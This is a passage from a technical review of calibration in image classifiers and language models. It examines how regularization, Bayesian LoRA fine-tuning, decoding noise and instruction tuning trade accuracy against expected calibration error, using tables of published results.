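| Model and test set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalties | ECE, ordinary | ECE, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 94.63% | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.75% | 77.66% | 0.092 | 0.013 |
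| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.31% | 80.94% | 0.172 | 0.036 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 93.40% | 93.90% | 0.064 | 0.022 |

Accuracy rarely fell by much. Across all 21 pairings of a model with a test set from the same source as its training data, ECE fell every time, while accuracy rose in 13 and fell in 8, never by more than 0.41 points. The largest loss came when a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was tested on the harder ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy dropped from 79.81% to 77.59%, though its ECE halved. Freezing a later, more accurate copy gave slightly higher accuracy in most settings but much worse calibration.

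Xie and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in their comparison. Temperature scaling would have left every answer unchanged, so their results do not establish that the extra training procedures are worthwhile when the test data resemble the training data.

### Where the pattern breaks

Carrell and colleagues observe both regularities in "most" settings and say that neither is universal. The second can fail in principle. A network could have a confidence of 1 on 76% of its training items and classify them all correctly, and a confidence of 0.5 on the rest and classify half of them correctly. Its training error would be 12% and its training ECE zero. Suppose it has the same mix of confidences on test items, but is right 88% of the time at both levels. Its test error is still 12%, so there is no generalization gap, yet its test ECE is 0.18.

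Later theory supports the general picture without proving this second regularity. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the expected difference between training and test ECE for yes-or-no classifiers by

√(8 × (I + B ln 2) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, B is the number of bins, and I measures how much the ECE values reveal about which examples were in the training set. The bound shrinks as data accumulate, but it is loose. With 10,000 examples and 21 bins, it cannot go below 0.108 even if I is zero, so it could not have predicted the ECE of under 0.05 in the car-and-truck experiment.

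The first regularity depends on how the model is trained. In *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, Fujisawa and Futami (2025) study training that adds a penalty on complex models to the squared error. For sufficiently flexible families of models, they prove that the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e), where λ is the strength of the penalty and e is how far the training objective is from its minimum. If λ is 0.01 and e is 0.03, the limit is 0.2, which guarantees very little. A heavy penalty and stopping training early are both common causes of underfitting, and both weaken this guarantee.

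Differentially private training is a case where the first regularity fails. It limits the influence of any single example by capping the size of its update (clipping) and adding random noise. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such training, given enough data, keeps binned calibration error similar on training and new data. That makes the second term of the inequality small but doesn't reduce the first. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) reports that training and test ECE were close to each other but both large. Removing the clipping while keeping the noise cut ECE dramatically and raised accuracy. A likely reason is that clipping upsets the balance between upward and downward pushes. If every update has the same size, 440 upward pushes still outweigh 60 downward ones after the probability has passed 0.88.

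An underfitted model can also be badly underconfident. If training stops while a network's raw scores are still small, it might be right on 75% of items with a confidence of only 0.55, for an ECE of 0.20, nearly three times model A's. Laplace-LoRA, a Bayesian method of fine-tuning, left a language model underconfident on ARC-Easy. Xie and colleagues examined three checkpoints of a ResNet-50 they trained on CIFAR-10. The earliest, from epoch 40, was poorly calibrated, with many low-confidence predictions, the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE. ECE was lowest at epoch 60, and accuracy was highest at epoch 200.

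## Image classifiers: regularization that lowers confidence faster than accuracy

An underfitted network often has a low calibration error because it never became confident. Some training methods make a network less confident even after it has learned a great deal. They are forms of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. By 2020, several of these methods had become popular ways to reduce overconfidence. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) examined their other effects.

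They start from the identity that applies when a network is overconfident in every bin:

ECE = mean confidence − accuracy.

Real networks meet this condition only roughly. Out of 100 bins, it held in 95 on CIFAR-100, 94 on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 86 on CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and 80 on ImageNet. Where it fails, ECE can only be larger than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

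A training method can therefore lower ECE by reducing confidence faster than accuracy, but once confidence drops below accuracy, reducing it further raises ECE.

### Four ways to make a network less confident

In ordinary training, the label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so a network that already classifies an image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

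Label smoothing takes a share ε of the probability in each training label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the true class gets 1 − ε + ε/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the setting Singh and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, log loss is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.955.

An entropy penalty leaves the label unchanged and subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss. Entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability, so the penalty favors less confident predictions. Singh and colleagues used a multiple of 0.1. With ten classes, the loss for an image the network has fully learned is then lowest at a confidence of about 0.9996, so the penalty lowers confidence much less than label smoothing does. In their tests, it improved calibration the least of the four methods.

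Focal loss multiplies each item's log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 3, this cuts the loss to an eighth at p = 0.5 and to a thousandth at p = 0.9, so the network gains almost nothing by moving from 0.9 to 0.99. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) relates focal loss to the entropy penalty by showing that it is never smaller than log loss minus γ times the entropy. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) shows that on yes-or-no questions, the probability that minimizes focal loss is closer to 0.5 than the one that minimizes log loss. If the true probability is 0.88, as in model A's "yes" group, focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.63. It is therefore not strictly proper, and *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that it can make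 classifiers either overconfident or underconfident. Focal loss gives good calibration only if its pull towards 0.5 roughly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label cat 0.7, dog 0.3. A setting called α controls how even the blends tend to be. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) also tried blending the images while keeping the plain label of the nearer one. That did not bring the same improvement in calibration, so the softened labels matter as well as the extra variety in the images.

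All of these methods can lower confidence too far. In one of Thulasidasan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, mixup with α = 0.4 raised accuracy from 95.12% to 96.16% and lowered ECE from 0.023 to 0.019. With α = 1, accuracy was still 96.04%, but ECE was 0.10 because the network had become underconfident. They also measured the overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error kept falling as α rose, which they attributed to underfitting.

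Combining two regularization methods can also lower confidence too far. *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.32% and an ECE of 0.036. Focal loss alone cut ECE to 0.012 and lowered accuracy by 0.37 points, though temperature scaling brought the ordinary network's ECE to 0.0075 without changing any predictions. Focal loss and mixup together gave an accuracy of 93.26% and an ECE of 0.279, so mean confidence was only about 65%.

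### What happened to accuracy

Singh and colleagues compared all four methods with ordinary log-loss training. They used three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one design each on STL-10, CUB-200 and ImageNet, and averaged most results over three runs. The table shows a selection of the results. The Brier score here sums the squared differences over all classes. The last column is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidences would give 0.5.

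| Test set and network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 81.48% | 0.067 | 0.275 | 0.870 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | Focal loss | 80.63% | 0.042 | 0.283 | 0.856 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.83% | 0.034 | 0.336 | 0.868 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Focal loss | 74.41% | 0.082 | 0.368 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mixup | 76.72% | 0.018 | 0.335 | 0.865 |
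| STL-10, VGG-16 | Ordinary | 84.09% | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.872 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | Mixup | 84.91% | 0.037 | 0.225 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Ordinary | 93.74% | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Label smoothing | 94.11% | 0.039 | 0.105 | 0.760 |

Focal loss on CUB-200 is the clearest case of ECE improving while the classifier got worse. Accuracy fell by 0.85 points. If the identity holds for both networks, mean confidence fell by 3.4 points, from about 88.2% to 84.8%, and ECE improved by the difference, about 2.5 points. The drop in accuracy is nearly three times the typical spread between runs. The rise in the Brier score is only slightly larger than that spread, so it is weaker evidence that the classifier got worse.

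On ImageNet, focal loss made every measure worse, including ECE. The network trained without focal loss was right on 77.9% of its training images, only about two points more than on the test images. This small generalization gap left little overconfidence to remove, so focal loss probably pushed confidence well below accuracy.

The two networks' ECE ranking reversed on ImageNet-v2, a set of newer photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 63.17% and its ECE rose to 0.081. The focal-loss network's accuracy fell to 61.82%, but its ECE improved from 0.082 to 0.048, even though it made about 50% more mistakes than on ImageNet. The simplest explanation is that it had been underconfident on ImageNet and its accuracy then dropped towards its confidence. Choosing between the two by ECE on ImageNet-v2 would favor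 the focal-loss network, which had worse accuracy, Brier score and AUROC.

Mixup did much better, improving accuracy, Brier score and ECE together on ImageNet and STL-10, with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and with DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. So a fall in ECE after regularization is not by itself evidence that the network has learned less. On CUB-200, mixup raised accuracy by more than a point and improved the Brier score, but ECE rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.070. AUROC was lower than after ordinary training in all five cases, though by only 0.003 on ImageNet.

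### Right answers that no longer stand out

Label smoothing improved the accuracy, ECE and Brier score of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.760, meaning its confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong. The Brier score improved despite this because gains elsewhere outweighed the loss. With DenseNet-121 on the same images, label smoothing left ECE at 0.028 and accuracy almost unchanged, while AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.736. In this case the Brier score worsened, from 0.074 to 0.085.

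Comparing networks by AUROC needs some care, because each score depends on which answers that network gets wrong. If a network gives 90 right answers with a confidence of 0.9, five wrong ones with 0.5 and five wrong ones with 0.9, its AUROC is 0.75. If a better network corrects the five low-confidence mistakes and leaves every confidence unchanged, AUROC falls to 0.47, because the only remaining mistakes are confident ones. Small drops alongside rising accuracy, such as mixup's on STL-10, may therefore be harmless. The 15-point drop for VGG-16 is too large for this explanation. If the two networks otherwise made the same mistakes, the extra right answers could account for only about one point.

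Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found the same effect of label smoothing in separate tests (*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, 2023). On CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC by six to nine points in all four network designs they tested. Focal loss had a less consistent effect. It lowered VGG-16's AUROC by more than six points in Singh and colleagues' study, but the AUROC of Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-110 stayed at 0.907 or 0.908 while its ECE dropped from 0.041 to 0.016.

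How much a lower AUROC matters depends on how many mistakes the user can accept. With Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-110, a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the right answers also let through about 45% of the wrong ones, with or without label smoothing. The difference lay among the most confident answers, which matter most to a user who can accept very few mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) set a limit of 1% errors among accepted answers on ImageNet, and none of their networks trained with label smoothing could meet it without rejecting nearly all answers. They also ranked one network's answers by confidence on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches. The most confident tenth contained 168 mistakes after ordinary training and 470 after label smoothing with ε = 0.1, even though smoothing lowered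 the error rate over the whole mixture.

This is odd at first sight, because smoothing treats every label alike. A network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would be less confident everywhere and would keep its ranking. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by the imperfect fit of real networks. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing adds a downward push on the highest raw score of

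ε × (q − 1/K),

where q is the true probability that the top answer is right. Take two photographs at the same confidence, one with q = 0.99 and the other with q = 0.60. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the pushes are about 0.099 and 0.060. The answer that deserves its confidence loses more of it.

The raw scores still contain some information that the probabilities have lost. Xia and colleagues divided each image's raw scores by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence, which largely restored the ranking. Ordinary recalibration doesn't restore it. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that process medical images, recalibration cut ECE by 54 to 77% but barely changed AUROC.

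### Does a better ranking lower ECE?

Singh and colleagues go a step further and rewrite the identity so that AUROC appears in it. They conclude that ECE falls if confidence falls or if AUROC rises. The step relies on a formula from earlier work,

average accuracy = a(1 − a)(2r − 1) + 1/2,

where a is the share of answers that are right and r is the AUROC. But the "average accuracy" in this formula is a different quantity from the accuracy in the identity. It describes someone who sets a confidence threshold, predicts that every answer above it is right and every answer below it is wrong, and averages the success of those predictions over many thresholds. The result even depends on how that person picks thresholds, since *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that the same area under the curve translates into expected loss in more than one way.

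For the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a = 0.937 and r = 0.909, so the formula gives 0.548, but the network's accuracy is 0.937. Its mean confidence is about 0.985, so the rewritten identity would give an ECE of 0.44, while the measured ECE is 0.048.

When a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Two such networks with the same accuracy and mean confidence therefore have the same ECE, even if one ranks its answers better and so has a higher AUROC. Training for better ranking may still improve calibration in practice. Singh and colleagues tested a method that trains an extra branch of the network to predict whether an answer is right. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.860 and lowered ECE from 0.191 to 0.140, though their formula does not explain why calibration improved.

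### Training for refinement and calibration together

Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, argue that refinement and calibration conflict only if the total error stays constant. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so lowering one raises the other when the total is fixed, but a network that learns more can lower both.

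Their method, RefCal, has two stages. The first trains the network to produce similar internal features for images of the same class and dissimilar ones for images of different classes. The second freezes those features and trains only a final layer, using an existing calibration method. The table shows four of the ten pairings they tried on CIFAR-100. "Margin-based smoothing" is a variant of label smoothing that limits how far apart the raw scores can be.

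| Calibration method | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with RefCal | ECE, alone | ECE, with RefCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (log loss) | 73.89% | 76.11% | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| Label smoothing | 74.66% | 75.81% | 0.110 | 0.092 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 75.92% | 75.93% | 0.048 | 0.085 |
| Mixup | 78.30% | 74.81% | 0.055 | 0.270 |

With RefCal, accuracy rose in nine of the ten pairings and ECE fell in eight, so the two can improve together. But the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100 both came from networks trained without RefCal. The gains were much larger on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. There, RefCal with log loss raised accuracy from 47.57% to 58.46% and cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.138.

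Some of the comparisons may make the method look better than it is. The first stage alone takes 1,000 passes through the training set, and Hebbalaguppe and colleagues acknowledge the extra training. Temperature scaling also raised the ECE of their ordinary CIFAR-100 network from 0.060 to 0.080, which suggests that the temperature was poorly fitted. They report better refinement in most pairings too, but they describe their measure as the separability of the classes, and its values on CIFAR-100 are mostly around 0.98. These values are therefore not comparable with the AUROC figures of Singh and colleagues, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

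## Language models: Bayesian fine-tuning, decoding and instruction tuning

Fine-tuning a large language model on a small dataset tends to make it overconfident, much as image classifiers become overconfident when they memorise a small set of photographs. Bayesian methods try to correct this by adding random noise to some of the model's weights and averaging the predictions. The noise lowers confidence, so it often lowers ECE, but it can also stop the model from learning or make it give wrong answers to questions it had already learned to get right.

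### Adapters with random weights

Most of this work builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on to some of the model's weight matrices. A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves them unchanged and uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model.

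Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, replace each number in A with a normal distribution that has a mean m and a standard deviation s. Every training step draws random values for A. The training objective is the average log loss plus a penalty, which for each entry of A is (apart from a constant)

(m² + s²) / (2σ²) − ln s.

Here σ is the width of the prior, a normal distribution centered at zero that describes where the weight might lie before any data come in.

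Accuracy can suffer if the prior is too narrow or too wide. For m = 0.2, the m² term is 0.5 when σ is 0.2 but 8 when σ is 0.05. A narrow prior therefore pulls the means more strongly towards zero, which keeps the adapter close to the pretrained model and weakens its fit to the new data. The frozen-copy penalties of Xie and colleagues also hold a model near an earlier version of itself. A wide prior allows more noise, because the penalty is lowest at s = σ.

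To answer a question, the method draws N versions of the adapter and averages their probabilities. If eight of ten versions give an option a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05, the average is 0.77, so the answer stays the same but the confidence drops. With more noise, the versions' predictions differ more often, the average moves closer to an even split, and some answers change.

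### A small dataset and a large loss of accuracy

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, on six question-answering tasks. The smallest, Winogrande-small, has 640 training examples, each a sentence with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. At four examples per step, 5,000 steps make about 31 passes through the data, which gives the model many chances to memorise it.

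The table compares BLoB with several other methods. Bayes by Backprop, an older technique with the same kind of objective, was also applied to A. Laplace-LoRA adds noise after ordinary fine-tuning. The last row is calculated for a predictor that always gives both words a probability of 50%.

| Winogrande-small | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.99% | 0.298 | 3.17 |
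| Bayes by Backprop | 56.54% | 0.218 | 1.40 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.20% | 0.042 | 0.60 |
| BLoB, means only | 70.89% | 0.206 | 0.91 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 69.07% | 0.094 | 0.63 |
| Always 50% | about 50% | about 0 | 0.693 |

Bayes by Backprop had a lower ECE than ordinary LoRA, but its accuracy was more than 12 points lower. If both models were overconfident in every bin, the gap in mean confidence was even larger, with about 98.8% for LoRA and 78.4% for Bayes by Backprop.

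The standard deviation across runs was 7.9 points for accuracy and 0.13 for ECE, so some runs may have trained almost normally while others stayed near chance. Underfitting is the likely explanation, because Wang and colleagues attribute the trouble with Bayes by Backprop to poor convergence, and ordinary LoRA learned much more from the same 640 sentences. Accuracy on the training sentences would confirm or rule this out, but the comparison covers only test data. On the other five tasks, Bayes by Backprop stayed within a point of ordinary LoRA's accuracy and changed ECE by less than 0.05.

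BLoB's means-only version had a slightly lower ECE than Bayes by Backprop and was 14 points more accurate, so Bayes by Backprop's lower accuracy was not necessary for its lower ECE.

### When always answering 50% has the better log loss

Log loss also improved under Bayes by Backprop, from 3.17 to 1.40, so the less accurate model has the better score even on a proper scoring rule, which is supposed to detect lost information. A useless model that always gives both words 50% would score 0.693, better than ordinary LoRA, Bayes by Backprop and BLoB's means-only version.

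The cause is log loss's heavy penalty for confident mistakes. If nearly all of ordinary LoRA's log loss comes from the 31% of items it got wrong, the average loss on those items was about 10, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.00004 for the correct word. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of the two options would give a lower log loss overall.

The answers still carry information, and recalibration can recover it. If we replace ordinary LoRA's confidence in every answer with its accuracy, 0.69, the log loss is 0.62. Doing the same for Bayes by Backprop gives about 0.68. Even this crude correction ranks the more accurate model first and a coin flip, with a log loss of 0.693, last. Real recalibration can still leave only a small margin over the coin flip. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that temperature scaling cut the log loss on this task from 2.75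 to 0.68, with an ECE that was still 0.128.

The Brier score limits the penalty for a mistake to 1, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. A two-option model that is always certain has a Brier score of one minus its accuracy, so it needs more than 75% accuracy to beat the 0.25 that comes from always stating 50%. Ordinary LoRA's Brier score would be about 0.30, which is again worse than always stating 50%. We can use a proper score to compare how much two models have learned only after correcting their miscalibration.

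### Runs that learned nothing

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model, on five yes-or-no tasks. Bayes by Backprop did far worse there.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Backprop | ECE, ordinary | ECE, Backprop | Log loss, ordinary | Log loss, Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 75.81% | 49.46% | 0.206 | 0.027 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
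| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 64.52% | 50.57% | 0.257 | 0.025 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 86.27% | 68.38% | 0.111 | 0.065 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 83.29% | 69.13% | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 77.67% | 62.16% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues mark RTE and WiC as training failures. On both tasks, the failed model had the lowest ECE of any method they tried. Its accuracy was at chance, and its log loss of 0.69 means it gave every answer a probability close to 50%.

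In the other three rows, the model appears to predict only the base rate. On MRPC and CoLA, accuracy was identical in every run to two decimal places, as it would be if the model always gave the same answer. If the more common answer makes up 68.38% of MRPC's items, always predicting that frequency gives a log loss of 0.62, and the model's was 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.62 for CoLA and 0.66 for BoolQ, compared with measured values of 0.62 and 0.67.

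Of the Bayesian results, these five cases come closest to demonstrating underfitting. A comparable adapter learned each task from the same data, but the failed adapters gave almost the same probabilities to every example. A network that had fitted its training set would have been far more confident. The failed adapters had lower ECE than ordinary LoRA in all five cases. Log loss was lower for the failed adapter on RTE and WiC, and for the working one on the other three tasks.

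### The same adapter with and without noise

BLoB's two rows in the Winogrande table come from one trained adapter. With zero samples, it uses the mean of each weight; with ten, it averages the predictions from ten noisy versions of the weights. Sampling lowered accuracy from 70.89% to 69.07% and ECE from 0.206 to 0.094. Training was the same in both cases, so underfitting cannot explain the difference. The noise added at prediction time changed some answers.

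Using ten samples lowered both ECE and log loss on all six tasks, but it also lowered accuracy on five of them, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. This is usually a good tradeoff. On Winogrande-small, for example, log loss fell from 0.91 to 0.63. The number of samples also matters, as accuracy on that task was only 66.30% with five samples.

On every Llama task, BLoB with ten samples stayed within one point of ordinary LoRA's accuracy and cut ECE by more than half. On RoBERTa, its accuracy was 2.2 points lower than LoRA's on BoolQ and 2.4 points lower on CoLA. Wang and colleagues suspect underfitting there, because the model is small and those two datasets are comparatively large. Log loss still improved, from 0.56 to 0.51 on BoolQ and from 0.53 to 0.46 on CoLA.

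They also varied the width of the prior on Winogrande-small from 0.05 to 0.25 and reported a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The penalty's learning rate rose in proportion, from 0.0025 to 0.0125, so the sweep changed two things at once. Every setting used ten samples. Any loss of accuracy could come from underfitting or from noise at prediction time.

### Too much noise can raise ECE as well

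Laplace-LoRA starts with an ordinary adapter and measures how steeply the loss rises when its weights move. It adds little noise in directions where the loss rises steeply, and noise up to the full width of the prior in flat directions. The method did very well on Winogrande-small, but on ARC-Easy's school science questions, accuracy fell from 86.55% for the starting adapter to 80.05%, and ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.333.

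Overconfidence alone cannot explain an ECE of about 0.33 at 80% accuracy. Confidence never exceeds 1, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.20. At least 0.13 must therefore come from answers on which the model was underconfident. If the model was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 47%.

Log loss barely changed despite the damage, moving from 0.90 to 0.88. When Wang and colleagues trained for five passes through the data instead of 5,000 steps, Laplace-LoRA failed on ARC-Easy again, with 66.49% accuracy and an ECE of 0.272. This time log loss got worse, rising from 0.79 to 1.41.

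The starting adapter had learned the task, so this is not underfitting in the usual sense. Too much noise is an obvious possible cause, though a poor estimate of the loss's steepness would have the same effect. Laplace-LoRA does not always fail this way, since Lin and colleagues list it at 85.4% accuracy on ARC-Easy with an ECE of 0.034.

### Newer adapters

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents BayesLoRA, which uses far fewer noise settings. Each column of B and the matching row of A form one direction of the adapter, and all the weights in a direction share one noise-to-signal ratio. Training removes the directions in which the noise is much larger than the signal.

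With ten samples, BayesLoRA's ECE on Winogrande-small fell from 0.293 to 0.206, and its accuracy fell from 70.43% to 69.40%. Sampling lowered ECE on all six tasks, while accuracy fell on four and rose on two.

Doyle and colleagues then compared BayesLoRA with BLoB at about the same number of trainable parameters. They report higher accuracy for BayesLoRA on almost all tasks and better calibration for BLoB, and call this a clear trade-off. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, BayesLoRA scored 81.80% and BLoB 81.52%, a difference well within the spread between runs, so there is no sign that BLoB failed to learn. BLoB's ECE was 0.038, against 0.109 for BayesLoRA.

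In a separate experiment, Doyle and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, another small language model, with increasing weight on the penalty. On two large datasets, MNLI and QQP, accuracy held steady at first, then fell sharply once the penalty had removed much of the adapter. This drop looks like underfitting caused by lost capacity. On the small datasets RTE and CoLA, accuracy peaked at moderate to high penalty weights, so the penalty was preventing overfitting there. The experiment measured accuracy and adapter size, but not calibration.

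Lin and colleagues make both A and B random and control each through a small random matrix. They also train with label smoothing, so the Bayesian part may not fully explain the calibration. They plot accuracy against ECE, averaged over the same six tasks with Llama2-7B. Bayesian-LoRA has the highest average accuracy, about 78%, and an average ECE of 0.050. Laplace-LoRA has a slightly lower ECE, 0.048, but is 1.8 points less accurate, so someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the less accurate method for a 0.002 reduction in ECE. A second plot, for Winogrande-small, shows Bayes by Backprop with accuracy near chance. Those figures are identical to the ones in *BLoB*, so they add no independent evidence.

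Their search over learning rates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is more informative. For each of four tasks, the table shows the most accurate setting they list and the one with the lowest ECE.

| Task | Setting | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Most accurate | 69.6% | 0.061 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Challenge | Lowest ECE | 60.1% | 0.044 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | Most accurate | 88.9% | 0.059 | 0.42 |
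| ARC-Easy | Lowest ECE | 85.6% | 0.030 | 0.48 |
| BoolQ | Most accurate | 86.4% | 0.031 | 0.28 |
| BoolQ | Lowest ECE | 84.9% | 0.019 | 0.32 |
| Winogrande-medium | Most accurate | 77.5% | 0.123 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande-medium | Lowest ECE | 73.4% | 0.037 | 0.54 |

On ARC-Challenge, choosing the setting with the lowest ECE reduces accuracy by more than nine points and improves ECE by only 0.017. The more accurate setting has the lower log loss on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and BoolQ, but on Winogrande-medium the better-calibrated setting does.

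Lin and colleagues list only settings that no other setting beats on accuracy, ECE and log loss together, so any improvement on one measure in this table must come with a loss on another. Underfitting is one possible reason for the 60.1%, but stronger regularization alone doesn't explain it, because that run had a weight decay of 0.31, while another with 0.50 reached 68.6%.

BLoB shows a similar pattern on newer models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics. On the smaller model, BLoB had an accuracy of 47.2% and an ECE of 0.084, compared with 49.8% and 0.122 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the larger model, BLoB had an accuracy of 60.4% and an ECE of 0.072, compared with 61.8% and 0.090. Either a weaker fit or sampling noise could produce this result. Bayesian-LoRA matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on accuracy in both cases and had a lower ECE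 than BLoB.

### Noise during decoding

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, usually those with the most confident predictions, instead of writing from left to right. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, add noise to such a model, Dream-7B, and use the averaged predictions to choose which blanks to fill, with which words, and how many at a time. They use training data only to shape the noise and don't train the model's weights.

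The prior has a standard deviation of 1/√λ, where λ is an adjustable setting. Jiang and Park tried values of λ from 1,000 down to 100, which increases the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.10. They tested on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The model's confidence in a program was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the program's tokens (words or pieces of words), each taken when the model filled in that token.

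The standard decoding method solved 57.6% of the problems with an ECE of 0.292. Adding noise to a single layer, with λ = 200, gave 58.4% and 0.147, so a moderate amount of noise roughly halved ECE without reducing accuracy. Weakening the prior further could lower ECE again but substantially reduce accuracy. That loss comes from excessive noise spoiling the output of a model that could already solve the problems, not from underfitting, because the underlying model is unchanged from its release. This is a good reason to cap the accuracy loss when choosing a noise level.

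Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given ones, gave a more awkward result. The standard method solved 18.9%, with an ECE of 0.665. Jiang and Park report two settings of their own:

| Countdown | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for accuracy | 32.1% | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| Chosen for calibration | 27.8% | 0.257 | 0.228 |

The less accurate setting has both the better Brier score and the better ECE. But this Brier score compares confidence with whether the answer was correct, so its baseline depends on accuracy. Always stating the average success rate would score 0.218 for the more accurate setting and 0.201 for the less accurate one. This difference in baselines accounts for 0.017 of the 0.039 difference between the two Brier scores. The rest is a real improvement in the confidences, although both settings still score worse than their baselines.

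### Instruction tuning raises both accuracy and ECE

Developers turn a pretrained "base" model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and human preferences. This usually makes the model more accurate and much more confident, the opposite of the effect of weight noise.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models in both forms on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table compares the two forms with the same plain prompt.

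| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier, base | Brier, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.197 | 0.381 |
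| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.142 | 0.226 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 (0.131 on the table's scale). Putting the question in the usual assistant chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

In all six pairs, the less accurate model has the lower ECE. This can also happen between models from different pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gets about half the questions wrong but has a lower ECE than the tuned Qwen3 30B, which gets 82% right. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks Qwen (0.128) ahead of Gemma (0.197).

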